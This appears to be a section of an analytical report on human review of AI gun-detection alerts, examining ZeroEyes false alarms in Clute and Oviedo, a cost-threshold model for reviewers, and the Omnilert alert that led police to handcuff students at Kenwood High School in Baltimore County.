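The best argument for human review is that without it, false positives can become so frequent that staff ignore the alarms. That happened in a district neighboring Kanawha County Schools in West Virginia, according to Bryan Carper, who runs security for Kanawha's 62 buildings. He told Security Informed that human review was very important to his district. His remarks came in the announcement that Kanawha was installing ZeroEyes, so they are better evidence about the neighbor's system than about ZeroEyes.

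In a later testimonial in ZeroEyes' *2025 Report & Analysis of Visible Firearms* (2025), Jonah Adkins says the largest district in his state has been "highly impressed" with the system's accuracy and speed. Adkins works for Advantage Technology, which helped install ZeroEyes in that district, Kanawha, so he has a stake in how the system is judged.

Customer retention is probably better evidence than customers' quotes. ZeroEyes said in its January 2026 release that it had kept 98 percent of its North American customers. A school that locked down every month because of false alarms would presumably cancel, so they are unlikely to be frequent at most sites. But some customers have long contracts. The Jonathan Alder district in Ohio committed $141,000 in 2023 to cover five buildings for five years, according to Matter News. And a school that has never received an alert has no false alarms to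 complain about, but it also has no evidence that the system works.

ZeroEyes has also found real guns. On the evening of November 30, 2023, it alerted police in Hobbs, New Mexico, to people with guns in the parking lot of a public pool. They were shooting clay targets dangerously close to a street. Police detained them and charged one, according to the company's announcement in Security Informed. The reviewer correctly identified the guns, and sending police was reasonable even though nobody was attacking anyone.

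Other successes are harder to check. The school edition of the 2025 report describes a visible weapon at "a suburban high school", followed by a lockdown and no injuries. It doesn't name the school or say whether anybody recovered a gun. The business edition, ZeroEyes' *Guns In Plain Sight* (2025), has a similar account of an arrest or detention at an unnamed subway station. Cases like these can show that reviewers sometimes confirm real guns, but not how often reviewers are wrong, because the company chooses which cases to publish.

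### Looking for independent figures

There appears to be no public, independent measurement of how often ZeroEyes' reviewers confirm an alert when no gun is present, or reject a real gun. Stanley complained in 2022 that the public lacked false positive and false negative rates. In *Students vote to end AI surveillance contract*, the school-safety researcher Riedman (2026) still described a lack of third-party testing. The text of the William & Mary referendum he reports on listed the missing accuracy data as one reason to end the contract, and 89.6 percent of student voters voted in favor.

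The SEPTA pilot could have filled part of the gap, because the transit agency said at the start that it would develop measures for evaluating the system. KYW Newsradio's *SEPTA ends pilot program that used artificial intelligence to detect guns* reports that the pilot ended after ten months, and the television station 6abc reports that it lasted a year. Alaimo blamed "archaic" camera equipment, while Riedman writes that the agency said the software couldn't reliably spot guns. These explanations are compatible, but both concern guns that the software missed, so neither shows how well the reviewers judged the images they received.

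The U.S. Department of Homeland Security may have seen better data. It gave ZeroEyes a full designation under the SAFETY Act, which limits legal liability for approved anti-terrorism products. According to the announcement in Defense and Munitions, ZeroEyes had to show a history of successful deployment and thorough testing. That is some evidence that the product works, but the announcement gives no error rate. Chicago may get another chance to collect one. CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system* reported in November 2026 that the city might try ZeroEyes.

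School districts haven't supplied the missing information about errors either. The superintendent in Dublin, Ohio, turned ZeroEyes down in April 2025 after a demonstration, writing that the district was "not comfortable with the product's reliability". He didn't say in the email, which Matter News obtained, whether he was worried about missed guns or false alarms.

The journalist Todd Feathers asked the school district in Seminole County, Florida, which includes Oviedo, for its counts of scans, correct detections, false positives and missed guns. The district replied that it had none of these, as Feathers documents in *ZeroEyes accuracy data*. It said the alerts were exempt from disclosure because they could reveal weaknesses in its security. It later said it had kept only one alert, from October 2023, because ZeroEyes sends alerts straight to the police. The district therefore couldn't have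 calculated an error rate even for its own schools.

Feathers obtained the contract. Under the clause he quotes, a reviewer sends an alert if there is "reasonable cause to conclude" that the image shows someone with a weapon, and only logs the image if there is reasonable cause to conclude that it doesn't. A blurry picture could easily give reasonable cause for both conclusions, and the clause leaves the decision to the reviewer's "sole and absolute discretion." The clause doesn't set a maximum error rate or require ZeroEyes to give the district a report on rejected images.

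But given the logging requirement, much of the missing data should exist, and ZeroEyes could probably count its rejected flags within a few hours. ZeroEyes keeps its detection images. In an older FAQ quoted by TheBlaze, the company said it did so partly to provide "forensic false positive reports"; the 2026 version offers "forensic detection reports" instead. The Iowa handout, however, reads "We never store data on detections".

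Wrongful rejections would take more work to count, because someone would have to look at the rejected images again. If a second team rechecked 10,000 of them and found no guns, the share of rejected images with guns would very likely be below 3 in 10,000. At 24,000 flags a day, the rough estimate from the reviewers' workload, reviewers could still be overlooking as many as seven gun images a day, so a useful audit would need a larger sample.

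The usual objection to publishing is that it would help attackers. James Miller, the superintendent of Jonathan Alder, told Matter News that publicizing security measures could teach people with harmful intent about "vulnerabilities, response gaps, and ways to circumvent protections." That is a fair reason not to publish a map of a school's cameras, but a much weaker reason to withhold a national total of false alarms, which wouldn't help anyone get a gun into a particular building.

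## Two ZeroEyes alerts that brought police where there was no gun: Clute and Oviedo

Reporters have documented two cases in which ZeroEyes reviewers confirmed an alert and police went to a school where nobody had a gun. The cases show what the reviewers mistook for a rifle and how people acted on the alerts, but two cases aren't enough to estimate the missing error rate.

### Clute, Texas, October 2023

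The Brazosport school district, south of Houston, installed ZeroEyes in February 2023. In an announcement that Law Officer published that month, the district's security director praised the trained veterans who would "verify the threat before first responders are notified."

Eight months later, on the morning of October 25, the software flagged an image of a student outside Brazoswood High School in Clute as parents dropped off their children. According to KPRC 2's *Brazoswood High School false active shooter lockdown prompts concerns* (2023), ZeroEyes staff sent the image to school officials, who locked the school down. District and city police responded. One father told the station that his daughter had texted him from her hiding place.

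The red box on the image contained no weapon. Dustin Brooks, ZeroEyes' chief customer officer, said the software had reacted to brush, shadows and a ditch in the background, and to the position of a person's arm, which looked as if it were holding an assault rifle. Brooks said the reviewers "erred on the side of safety" and told the school they believed the image showed a rifle. The Beacon's *Lawmakers OK funding to use AI to spot guns in Kansas schools* (2025) describes what they saw as a "shadowy blob". This seems to be one of the images that are hard for anyone to judge, where human review helps least.

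School officials also had the picture, and they still ordered the lockdown. They may have studied it and agreed with the reviewers, or they may have simply trusted them. That trust would have been reasonable, since the district had bought the service on the understanding that trained people would check alerts first. But if officials did rely on the reviewers, the review made a false alarm more convincing.

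ZeroEyes executives apologized for any fear or disruption, though Brooks defended the decision to send the alert. The district said it was discussing the false alarm with the company and changing its own security procedures. It also offered some evidence that the review worked, saying that over the previous months reviewers had dismissed an unspecified number of other photos of possible weapons before any alert reached school officials.

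### Oviedo, Florida, December 2025

On December 9, 2025, a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo walked down a hallway in camouflage and a tactical vest, holding a clarinet against his shoulder like a rifle. The software flagged him and a reviewer confirmed the alert. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reconstructs what happened next from the police report.

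The alert to police described a man in camouflage with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway". The school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that the image had been reviewed more closely and the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found the boy with his clarinet. He had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day, and he said he hadn't known that the way he was holding the clarinet would set off an alert. Police took no further action.

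It isn't clear whether anyone at the school chose the lockdown, as officials did in Clute. In a letter reproduced in WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025), Principal Melissa Laudani wrote only that the student's behavior "triggered the Code Red to activate."

The dispatchers caught the reviewer's mistake, even though the reviewer specializes in identifying guns and they do not. They had more time, and they may also have known that the search had found nothing, which would have made them more skeptical of the image. They may also have had more footage to look at. The Post says they reviewed the image that ZeroEyes had flagged, but WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* says the correction followed a further review of the school's security cameras. If the image alone was enough, the reviewer could have avoided the mistake by looking for longer.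 If the correction depended on other footage, the reviewer would have needed access to it and time to find it. ZeroEyes says its reviewers do use other available camera angles.

The costume made the image more alarming to anyone who didn't know about the dress-up day. People at the school presumably knew, but a reviewer in Pennsylvania or Hawaii would not have known unless someone had told the company. ZeroEyes telephones the site only after it has sent the alert.

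### The dispute over the word "error"

ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an ..." He said it was better to send police than not to. The district declined to comment to the newspaper, but its superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the safety system had worked as intended.

The alert was false, because a clarinet is neither a gun nor an imitation of one, but the decision to send it could still have been sensible. Under ZeroEyes' contract with the district, reviewers need only "reasonable cause", not certainty. Alaimo said the student appeared to be aiming at a door and strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad." If that description is fair, most people would probably have sent the alert.

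We can't tell from one case whether the reviewer's judgment was sound, because that depends on how often equally threatening images turn out to show guns. If nine in ten do, Oviedo was bad luck, but if only one in fifty does, reviewers are seeing guns far too readily, even though each mistake will look excusable on its own. ZeroEyes told The Beacon that the frequency of false alerts isn't a number "that we put out there." Virgil Peck, a Kansas state senator who doubts the technology, said he suspected that the company had the number and didn't want to share it.

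Alaimo was defending a policy of sending alerts even when the reviewer has doubts, which may be a good policy even if the reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a gun. The ACLU's Chad Marlow gave a similar warning that reviewers under time pressure will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon," but his worry is that the pressure influences what they report seeing. If a reviewer reports a rifle because the software identified one, the check has lost much of the independence that made it worth paying for.

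Brooks' explanation of the Clute alert, that the analysts were erring on the side of safety, implies they had some doubt, but they told the school they believed the object was a rifle. A principal who hears "we can't rule out a rifle" might look at the picture again before locking the doors. The Oviedo alert may have been clearer about the uncertainty, since the police report mentions a "suspected" weapon, although that could be the officer's wording.

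The review still made the Oviedo alarm seem credible after people knew it was false. Ciullo told WKMG that the incident was "serious enough that a professional thought the school should go into lockdown." If she meant the ZeroEyes reviewer, she overstated that person's role, which is to decide whether an image shows a gun. Ciullo also objected that the school's letter to families left out the costume. The letter didn't mention the reviewer either. It attributed the alert to "an automated system" and asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy had told police he wasn't aware of doing that.

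### The rule behind "a fraction of a doubt"

Alaimo said that superintendents, school resource officers, police chiefs and security directors all want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt." JT Wilkins, ZeroEyes' head of sales, told The Beacon that false alarms happen but that the company would rather err on the side of caution. Neither quantified this preference, but it has a standard mathematical form.

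Let *p* be the probability that a flag shows a gun, given everything the reviewer can see. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of rejecting a real gun. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If the reviewer rejects it, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Confirming is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

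*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 divided by 1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

| How many times worse a miss is | Confirm if the chance of a gun is above | False alarms per real gun, for images right at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A ratio of 1,000 is fairly easy to reach. If one false lockdown counts as 1 unit of harm and one death as 100,000, a shooting with ten deaths comes to a million. Most visible guns don't lead to a shooting, and an alert can't prevent every death when one does. If one visible gun in 100 precedes such an attack, and an alert prevents a tenth of the harm on average, rejecting a real gun does 1,000 units of expected harm. These inputs are invented, and the result changes in proportion to each. If alerts prevent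 only a hundredth of the harm, the ratio drops to 100 and the threshold rises to 1 percent.

The rule still lets reviewers dismiss some flags. If one flag in 10,000 shows a gun, the average flag starts with a 0.01 percent chance of showing one, well below the 0.1 percent threshold. But an image crosses the threshold if it is only about ten times as likely to come from a gun as from something harmless. A person in camouflage with a long dark object at his shoulder would easily meet that test. The rule is also hard to follow precisely, because nobody can tell a 0.05 percent chance from a 0.5 percent chance by glancing at a blurry picture. In practice, reviewers probably send an alert unless they are sure there is no gun.

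Reviewers are sometimes sure of what an image shows. Brian Graham, the superintendent in Grand Island, New York, told The Beacon that people had brought toy guns onto his campuses and that ZeroEyes staff had recognized them as fakes. He also said the system had detected a school resource officer's black gun against a black jacket. Graham is a satisfied customer who had just signed a second three-year contract, but his account suggests that the reviewers do more than forward doubtful images.

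### What the rule means for the promise to eliminate false alarms

Suppose 1,000 flags include 10 obvious guns, 940 images that obviously show no gun, and 50 ambiguous images, each with a 1 percent chance of showing a gun. A strict reviewer who confirms only the 10 obvious guns causes no false alarms but misses an average of 0.5 real guns. A reviewer who confirms any image with at least a 0.1 percent chance of showing a gun also confirms the 50 ambiguous ones. This reviewer catches the guns the strict one misses but causes an average of 49.5 false alarms, which lowers precision from 100 percent to 17.5 percent.

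If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the strict reviewer's policy causes 500 units of harm and the cautious reviewer's causes 49.5. So ZeroEyes can defend sending doubtful alerts, but it can't also promise "zero false positives" or tell customers, as its FAQ does, that any alert they receive is a real threat. A reviewer who confirms whenever there is a fraction of a doubt will knowingly send some false alarms, and will send more of them as the threshold drops.

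The promise also weakens the case for the policy. Sending a school an image with a 1 percent chance of showing a gun makes sense if the staff treat it as a 1 percent chance, perhaps by having someone check the hallway camera. If they believe that every alert is real, they will respond to the same image with a lockdown and armed police. That makes a false alarm much more harmful, so ZeroEyes would need a higher probability of a gun to justify sending an alert.

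### Which costs to count

The people on Alaimo's list would all be blamed if a shooter got past them. Students, parents and patrol officers are not on it, though much of the harm from a false alarm falls on them. Customers don't necessarily choose the threshold either, since the Seminole County contract leaves each image to the reviewer's discretion.

The most obvious harm is fear. "Everybody was scared," the father in Clute told KPRC 2. He could see that the lockdown was done for safety, but he also compared false alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, a training organization, similarly warned of "alarm fatigue" in The Washington Post. The formula doesn't account for this fatigue, because it treats each alert separately, while fatigue carries over from one alert to the next. If repeated false alarms lead staff to ignore one alert in five,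 the system loses a fifth of its value when someone brings a real gun.

Klinger also pointed to the danger of armed police arriving at a school to look for a shooter. Oviedo police said afterward that the children "were never in any danger." There was no gunman, but an armed officer was searching for a man with a rifle while the boy who matched the description hid in the band room. Matthews reports that four teenagers in Baltimore County allege that officers drew guns and handcuffed them after a false alert from Omnilert's software.

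An officer's gun can go off during a search even when there is no gunman. *Orlando police officer accidentally fires rifle during middle school lockdown* (Morgan, 2026) describes a search of Lake Nona Middle School in February 2026, after a 911 call about a possibly armed person. Police found no such person, but one officer's rifle went off. Associated Press' *Florida officer's gun fires during sweep after school threat* reports that an officer's gun fired during a sweep in Jacksonville after a false threat, and the bullet hit a sidewalk. Nobody was hurt in either case, and neither began with a camera alert. The two cases show that the risk exists but not how large it is.

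The worst outcome is that an officer shoots someone over an object that isn't a firearm. This happened in Seminole County, the same district, in 2006. *Fla. Middle Schooler Dies After Standoff With Police* (Bradley, 2006) describes how officers cornered 15-year-old Christopher Penley in a school restroom. He had a pellet gun that they believed was real, and an officer fatally shot him after he pointed it at a deputy. Penley's case differs importantly from Oviedo because he had a realistic weapon and aimed it at someone. But an officer told that a trained analyst saw a rifle may also have very little time to notice that it is a clarinet.

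Even a very small risk of this kind can change the threshold. Suppose one false alarm in 10,000 ends in a death. If a death counts as 100,000 units, that raises the average harm of a false alarm from 1 unit to 11. The threshold then rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, and the 50 ambiguous images in the example, each with a 1 percent chance of showing a gun, should no longer go out. The true risk may be well below one in 10,000, but a company that leaves it out will set its threshold too low. In *Trusted by Design*, a marketing leaflet whose file name is dated six days before the Oviedo lockdown, ZeroEyes acknowledged that false alarms and missed detections can both "put lives at risk."

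### Looking again

The rule assumes that a reviewer must confirm or reject the flag at once, but the reviewer can also keep looking. Suppose another 30 seconds would clear 80 percent of the false flags without rejecting any real guns, but would reduce the value of a real alert by 5 percent. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a gun is below about 1.6 percent. If a false alarm does 11 units of harm, that limit rises to about 15 percent. For the most doubtful images, speed may therefore do more harm than good, although Wilkins is right that faster responses can save lives.

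From Alaimo's description, the Oviedo reviewer probably thought the chance of a gun was much higher than 15 percent. If so, it was right to send the alert immediately, and the useful next step was to keep studying the image while police were on their way. A correction at that stage takes almost no effort and could reach the officer before the search begins. ZeroEyes says it stays in contact with responders until the scene is secure, but in the published accounts of Oviedo, the correction came from the dispatchers.

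A second look requires enough reviewers. News From The States reported that ZeroEyes had eight, split between Philadelphia and Hawaii, when it was operating in 47 states. If that was the whole review staff and they worked 40 hours a week, about two would have been on duty at any time. Each alert keeps two reviewers on the phone, so nobody would have been free to look at the picture again. The operations center doubled in size in 2025, so there may be more reviewers now.

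## Baltimore County: thousands of alerts and one armed police response

In Clute and Oviedo, nobody corrected the ZeroEyes reviewers' mistake until the school was in lockdown and police were on their way. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a second group of people checks alerts after the vendor's reviewers and before the police. The county's public school system has about 111,000 students in 165 schools and has used Omnilert's gun detection software since 2023. A state investigator has published figures on what happened to the alerts, which nobody appears to have done for a ZeroEyes customer.

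### Two layers of review

Omnilert lets customers use both its monitors and the school's security team, and Baltimore County does so. The monitors look at the flags first and forward some to the district. Staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate each one and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody is supposed to do anything more.

Principals and safety assistants in the building also receive the alert, as do some police personnel. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) explains that other administrators and staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". They can see the picture, but the safety office makes the decision.

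A monitor decides whether an image might show a gun, while the safety office decides whether the school needs the police. Both can be right if the monitor forwards an alert about a prop rifle and the safety office cancels it.

A second layer of review also gives the monitors a good reason to forward doubtful images. Under the rule from the Oviedo case, the threshold for confirming a flag was about a 0.1 percent chance of a real gun if a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alert takes only a few minutes of the safety office's time, it might do a hundredth as much harm, and the threshold drops to 0.001 percent. The monitors can then forward almost anything they can't rule out, as long as the safety office does stop the false alerts.

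The district's statement leaves out the first layer of review, the company's monitors. It says that Omnilert "automatically generates an alert" and that district staff review it immediately. Yet Matthews reports that the district allocated $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5 per student.

The Banner reports that the contract costs $2.6 million over three years, ending in 2027. That works out to between $91 and $124 a camera per year, depending on which of two published camera counts is right. William & Mary pays ZeroEyes at least $200 a camera, and Chicago's transit authority paid about $800. If the $2.6 million includes the monitoring, human review of the images accounts for roughly two-thirds of the price.

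### What the inspector general counted

The figures come from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog for public schools. It opened an investigation after police handcuffed students outside Kenwood High School in October 2025 over an object that wasn't a gun. According to The Banner, the office had received several complaints, including one that the district was operating "an ineffective and inefficient artificial intelligence." It published its report the following month.

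The inspector general found that Omnilert had sent district staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 percent required a call to law enforcement. Judging human review from this figure requires knowing whether the monitors had already checked those alerts. If the 1 percent referred to everything the software flagged, it would mostly reflect the software's accuracy, and the monitors might have been removing nearly all of the mistakes.

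The figure of less than 1 percent apparently covers only alerts that had already passed Omnilert's monitors. Matthews reports that the company's "monitoring system" first filtered out 96 percent of the flagged objects, and that the figure applies to the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025. The Banner's description of alerts "sent to staff" fits this account.

The published accounts don't give the exact number of alerts, but "thousands" means at least 2,000. The rest of the funnel follows from the two percentages:

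| Stage | If 2,000 alerts reached the district | If 5,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Filtered out before reaching the district | 48,000 | 120,000 |
| Forwarded to the district | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Required a call to police | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 50 |

In the middle column, filtering would cut the safety office's alerts from 68 a day to about three. The filtering costs at most about $22 per flag. Fewer than one flag in 2,500 ended in a justified call to the police.

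How much of the filtering people did is less certain. Matthews says monitoring staff review alerts that "meet a set threshold", so software may discard some flagged objects before anyone sees them. If people did all the filtering, they rejected 96 of every 100 flags. If software first removed 50 of those 100, people rejected 46 of the remaining 50, or 92 percent. If software removed 90, people rejected 6 of the remaining 10, or 60 percent.

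The same uncertainty affects the false confirmation rate. If people did all the filtering and hardly any flags showed guns, the rate was about 4 percent, counting replicas as gun-free. If software first removed half of the flags, the rate was about 8 percent. Both are well above the 2 percent in the worked example at the start, but they don't necessarily mean the monitors did poor work, since monitors know that someone else will look at the alerts they confirm.

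Counts of the cameras also differ. The inspector general counted 9,500, according to The Banner, while the district gave the number as "over 7,000" in its statement. The lower figure may be out of date, because it already appeared in the 2023 deployment announcement, published in Security Systems News as *Baltimore County Public Schools to deploy Omnilert AI active shooter solution*. Or the district may own 9,500 cameras and have connected only some of them to Omnilert.

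Baltimore County's 2,000 alerts in two years on 9,500 cameras come to one alert for every 9.5 years of camera operation. At William & Mary, ZeroEyes sent five alerts in three months on up to 400 cameras, or about one for every 20 years. The gap would be wider if Baltimore County had fewer cameras or more alerts. This fits the idea that reviewers forward more alerts when someone else will review them next, but five alerts are too few to be strong evidence, and a college campus differs from a school full of teenagers.

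### Why an alert that didn't need police may still have shown a gun

The students' lawsuit over Kenwood cites the inspector general's report for the claim that more than 99 percent of the district's alerts were false positives, but the report doesn't support that. As Matthews points out, some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. If 30 of every 100 forwarded alerts showed a replica, for example, at most 70 would be false alarms in the strict sense, even though the district had no reason to call the police about 99 of them.

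Some of the other 99 could also have shown real guns. The software might have flagged a police officer holding a weapon, and the safety office would rightly have canceled that alert. Staff might also have canceled an alert that showed a student's gun. If nobody found the gun later, the records would show only a cancellation.

The lawsuit's figure may still be fairly close to the truth about how often forwarded alerts showed a dangerous gun. Anyone having a gun at a school without permission would normally require the police, so fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that passed the monitors showed what the safety office recognized as a dangerous gun.

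In November 2025, police searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, after an Omnilert alert, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. Staff moved students to a supervised area during the search, and the officers found no weapon. It isn't clear whether the safety office had validated the alert. If it had, both layers of review passed an alert that probably didn't show a gun.

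Julian Jones, a county councilman who had asked for a review after Kenwood, said in the district's statement that the school system and the police had given him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes." The statement doesn't describe the examples.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends. They were eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home from football practice. The district's timeline runs as follows:

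| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert went out to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and the police department's Maryland Safe Schools facilitator reviewed the alert and canceled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
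| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's monitors apparently made the first mistake. The students' lawyers allege in *Omnilert* (2026), a Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law web page summarizing the complaint, that the company's human reviewers "missed the error" and forwarded the alert to school and police officials. No court has ruled on this, but it fits the service the district was paying for. Omnilert has maintained that its system operated as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. That defense works for the software but is less convincing for a service that includes human review, because if the complaint is right, Omnilert's own reviewers had already checked the alert.

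The complaint also says the software gave a 90 percent probability that a firearm was present. That score doesn't establish a nine-in-ten chance of a gun. The monitoring system discarded 96 percent of the software's flags, and hardly any of the rest needed the police. If scores that high were common and accurate, most of the flags would have shown guns, so either Kenwood's score was unusual or the scores run far too high. The published accounts don't say whether the monitors could see the score, but a reviewer who did would have had one more reason to accept the flag.

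The second layer worked, with three people looking at the alert and rejecting it within about two minutes. In the earlier example of images that fool everybody, adding a second reviewer hardly reduced errors. Either Kenwood's alert wasn't such an image, or the safety staff knew something the monitors didn't. They may have known, for instance, that football players wait on those benches in the evening. Deciding whether to send police might also have made them look harder for an innocent explanation.

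Police arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes what happened next, according to the complaint. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with their guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them, finding no weapons. As the police left, one officer thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

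Even if Allen had been holding a gun, this would have been a poor way to get the report to the police. They arrived six minutes after the principal contacted the officer. If the safety office had validated the alert at 7:06 and called the police directly, the police could have arrived at about 7:12.

### A chip bag or a hand

Accounts differ on what the software reacted to. The students' lawyers say it flagged the bag of chips as a gun. A company spokesperson similarly told The Banner that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture.

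The inspector general concluded instead that Omnilert was responding to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and did not detect "a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". Investigators saw an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", held near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflectivity played a part, and Simpson mentions both the hand movements and the bag.

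These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The item in Allen's hand was presumably the bag, and software of this kind responds to patterns in the whole image, so a hand closed around something shiny can look more like a gun than the hand or the object would alone. Erasing the bag from the picture and running the software again could help show whether the hand or the bag mattered more, but none of the published accounts mentions such a test.

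If the foil caused the alert, Omnilert could train the software on pictures of snack bags, but if the hand caused it, a phone or a set of keys could trigger another. The false alert in Clute also depended partly on the position of someone's arm, which suggests that posture is a recurring problem and can fool reviewers as well as software.

The inspector general also found no racial bias in the flag, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. ZeroEyes made the same argument to Iowa legislators. Checking it in either case would require a breakdown of the false flags by race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his friends had been white, a question no test of the software could settle.

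### How a canceled alert still reached the police

Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that "when something really, really bad happens, you have multiple failure points," which fits the Kenwood case.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Three of them presumably canceled it, and the other twelve could see a picture of a supposed gunman but had no part in deciding what to do. If 2,000 alerts each went to twelve such people, there were 24,000 chances for somebody to miss a cancellation and act. One known failure in 24,000 is a remarkably good record, but that failure ended with police pointing guns at teenagers. The district can't expect people to read their text messages much more reliably than that, so it would have to change the system to prevent another case.

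The safety office's cancellation message was also easy to miss. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as another text. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", so anyone who examined the image closely was less likely to see that the alert had been canceled.

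The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that the grounds were clear. The Banner's account doesn't make clear whether the attempt to reach safety staff came before or after the report to the school resource officer. The principal may have tried to follow the procedure and had nobody to ask, or may have reported to the officer first, in which case asking safety staff beforehand might have prevented the encounter.

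According to the complaint, the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot, which would have kept showing a suspected gun after the safety office canceled the alert. The officer then called the precinct, and the police who responded were told of a suspicious person with a weapon. Each person in this chain had more reason to believe the report than the one before, because a flag that software had scored and three people had rejected had become a report of an armed person, made by a school principal and relayed by a police officer.

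The principal had enlarged the image and may have responded partly because it seemed to show a gun. A principal who knew that the service employs monitors to remove mistakes would also have had good reason to take its alert seriously. It isn't clear from the published accounts how much the principal knew about the monitors.

Training was another weakness. School officials told the inspector general that administrators had received in-person training before the district switched the system on, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because the district had no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. Administrators were supposed to deal directly with central office security staff during an incident, but the principal went to the school resource officer instead.

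Finally, the safety office had no way to stop the response once the police were involved. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control over alert notifications at that stage, which could create dangerous situations. According to the district's timeline, "No further action was taken in the Omnilert system" after the cancellation, even though police cars were driving to the school.

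Ten people in the police department had received the original notification, and the department's own facilitator had helped cancel the alert eleven minutes before the principal's report. But according to Simpson, the responding officers hadn't seen the cancellation. After the searches, one of them said, "It's the Omnilert," so at least one officer knew or guessed where the report had come from. A call to the facilitator between 7:17 and 7:23 could have corrected the report.

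### What the inspector general recommended

The inspector general asked the district's safety office to reconsider how many people receive alerts. The report also recommended that staff view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. It called for training the district's executive staff and the police twice a year on what to do when an alert arrives.

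Moving to the app is probably the most useful of these changes. An app could show "canceled" across the picture, where someone zooming in would see it. But it would not update a screenshot already shared outside the app.

Cutting the number of recipients would help only if the district removed the right ones. Taking all ten police recipients off the list would not have prevented the Kenwood response, because the principal made the report. But the principal is one of the people the district would most want to warn about a real gun, since someone in the building can lock the doors before the police arrive.

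The district could also hold each alert back until the safety office had validated it. At Kenwood, the principal would then never have seen the picture. During a real attack, the warning would arrive one or two minutes later, if the safety office always works as fast as it did that evening. According to the inspector general's figures, principals would be spared at least 99 alerts that didn't need the police for each one that did. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how often principals act on an alert without waiting. They seem to do so rarely, since only one case is known among thousands of alerts.

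The students' lawyers want the police dispatch system to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers to be told when a report began with an AI alert. These measures might well have stopped the Kenwood response if the resource officer had told the precinct where the report came from. The lawyers also recommend that nobody be able to override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. That would give the safety office's decision the authority it is already supposed to have under the district's procedure.

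None of the inspector general's recommendations reported by The Banner and WMAR concerns Omnilert's monitors. The inspector general seems to have concentrated on what happened after the alert reached the district, where the worst failures occurred. But every false alert the monitors forward gives about twelve people another chance to miss a cancellation. If the monitors forwarded half as many false alerts without rejecting any real guns, there would be half as many opportunities for another armed police response like the one at Kenwood.

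Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended Omnilert within days of the incident, and school officials said it had worked as intended. About a week later, the district announced retraining, promised to add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training, and told administrators to take concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

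After the inspector general's report, the district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators in November 2025. Police partners had also taken part in retraining, and the department had reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedures. The district told WMAR that the report "affirms the information we provided" after the district's own review, and it praised its "multi-tiered approach" to safety. The report confirms the district's timeline, but it also found weaknesses in the procedures that connect those tiers.

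Another state inquiry, a two-year study by the Maryland Center for School Safety, is unlikely to add much to the public record on Baltimore County. The study covers ways to detect weapons in middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. According to the center's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), its published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it.

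## ShotSpotter: a gunshot review center whose alerts have been audited

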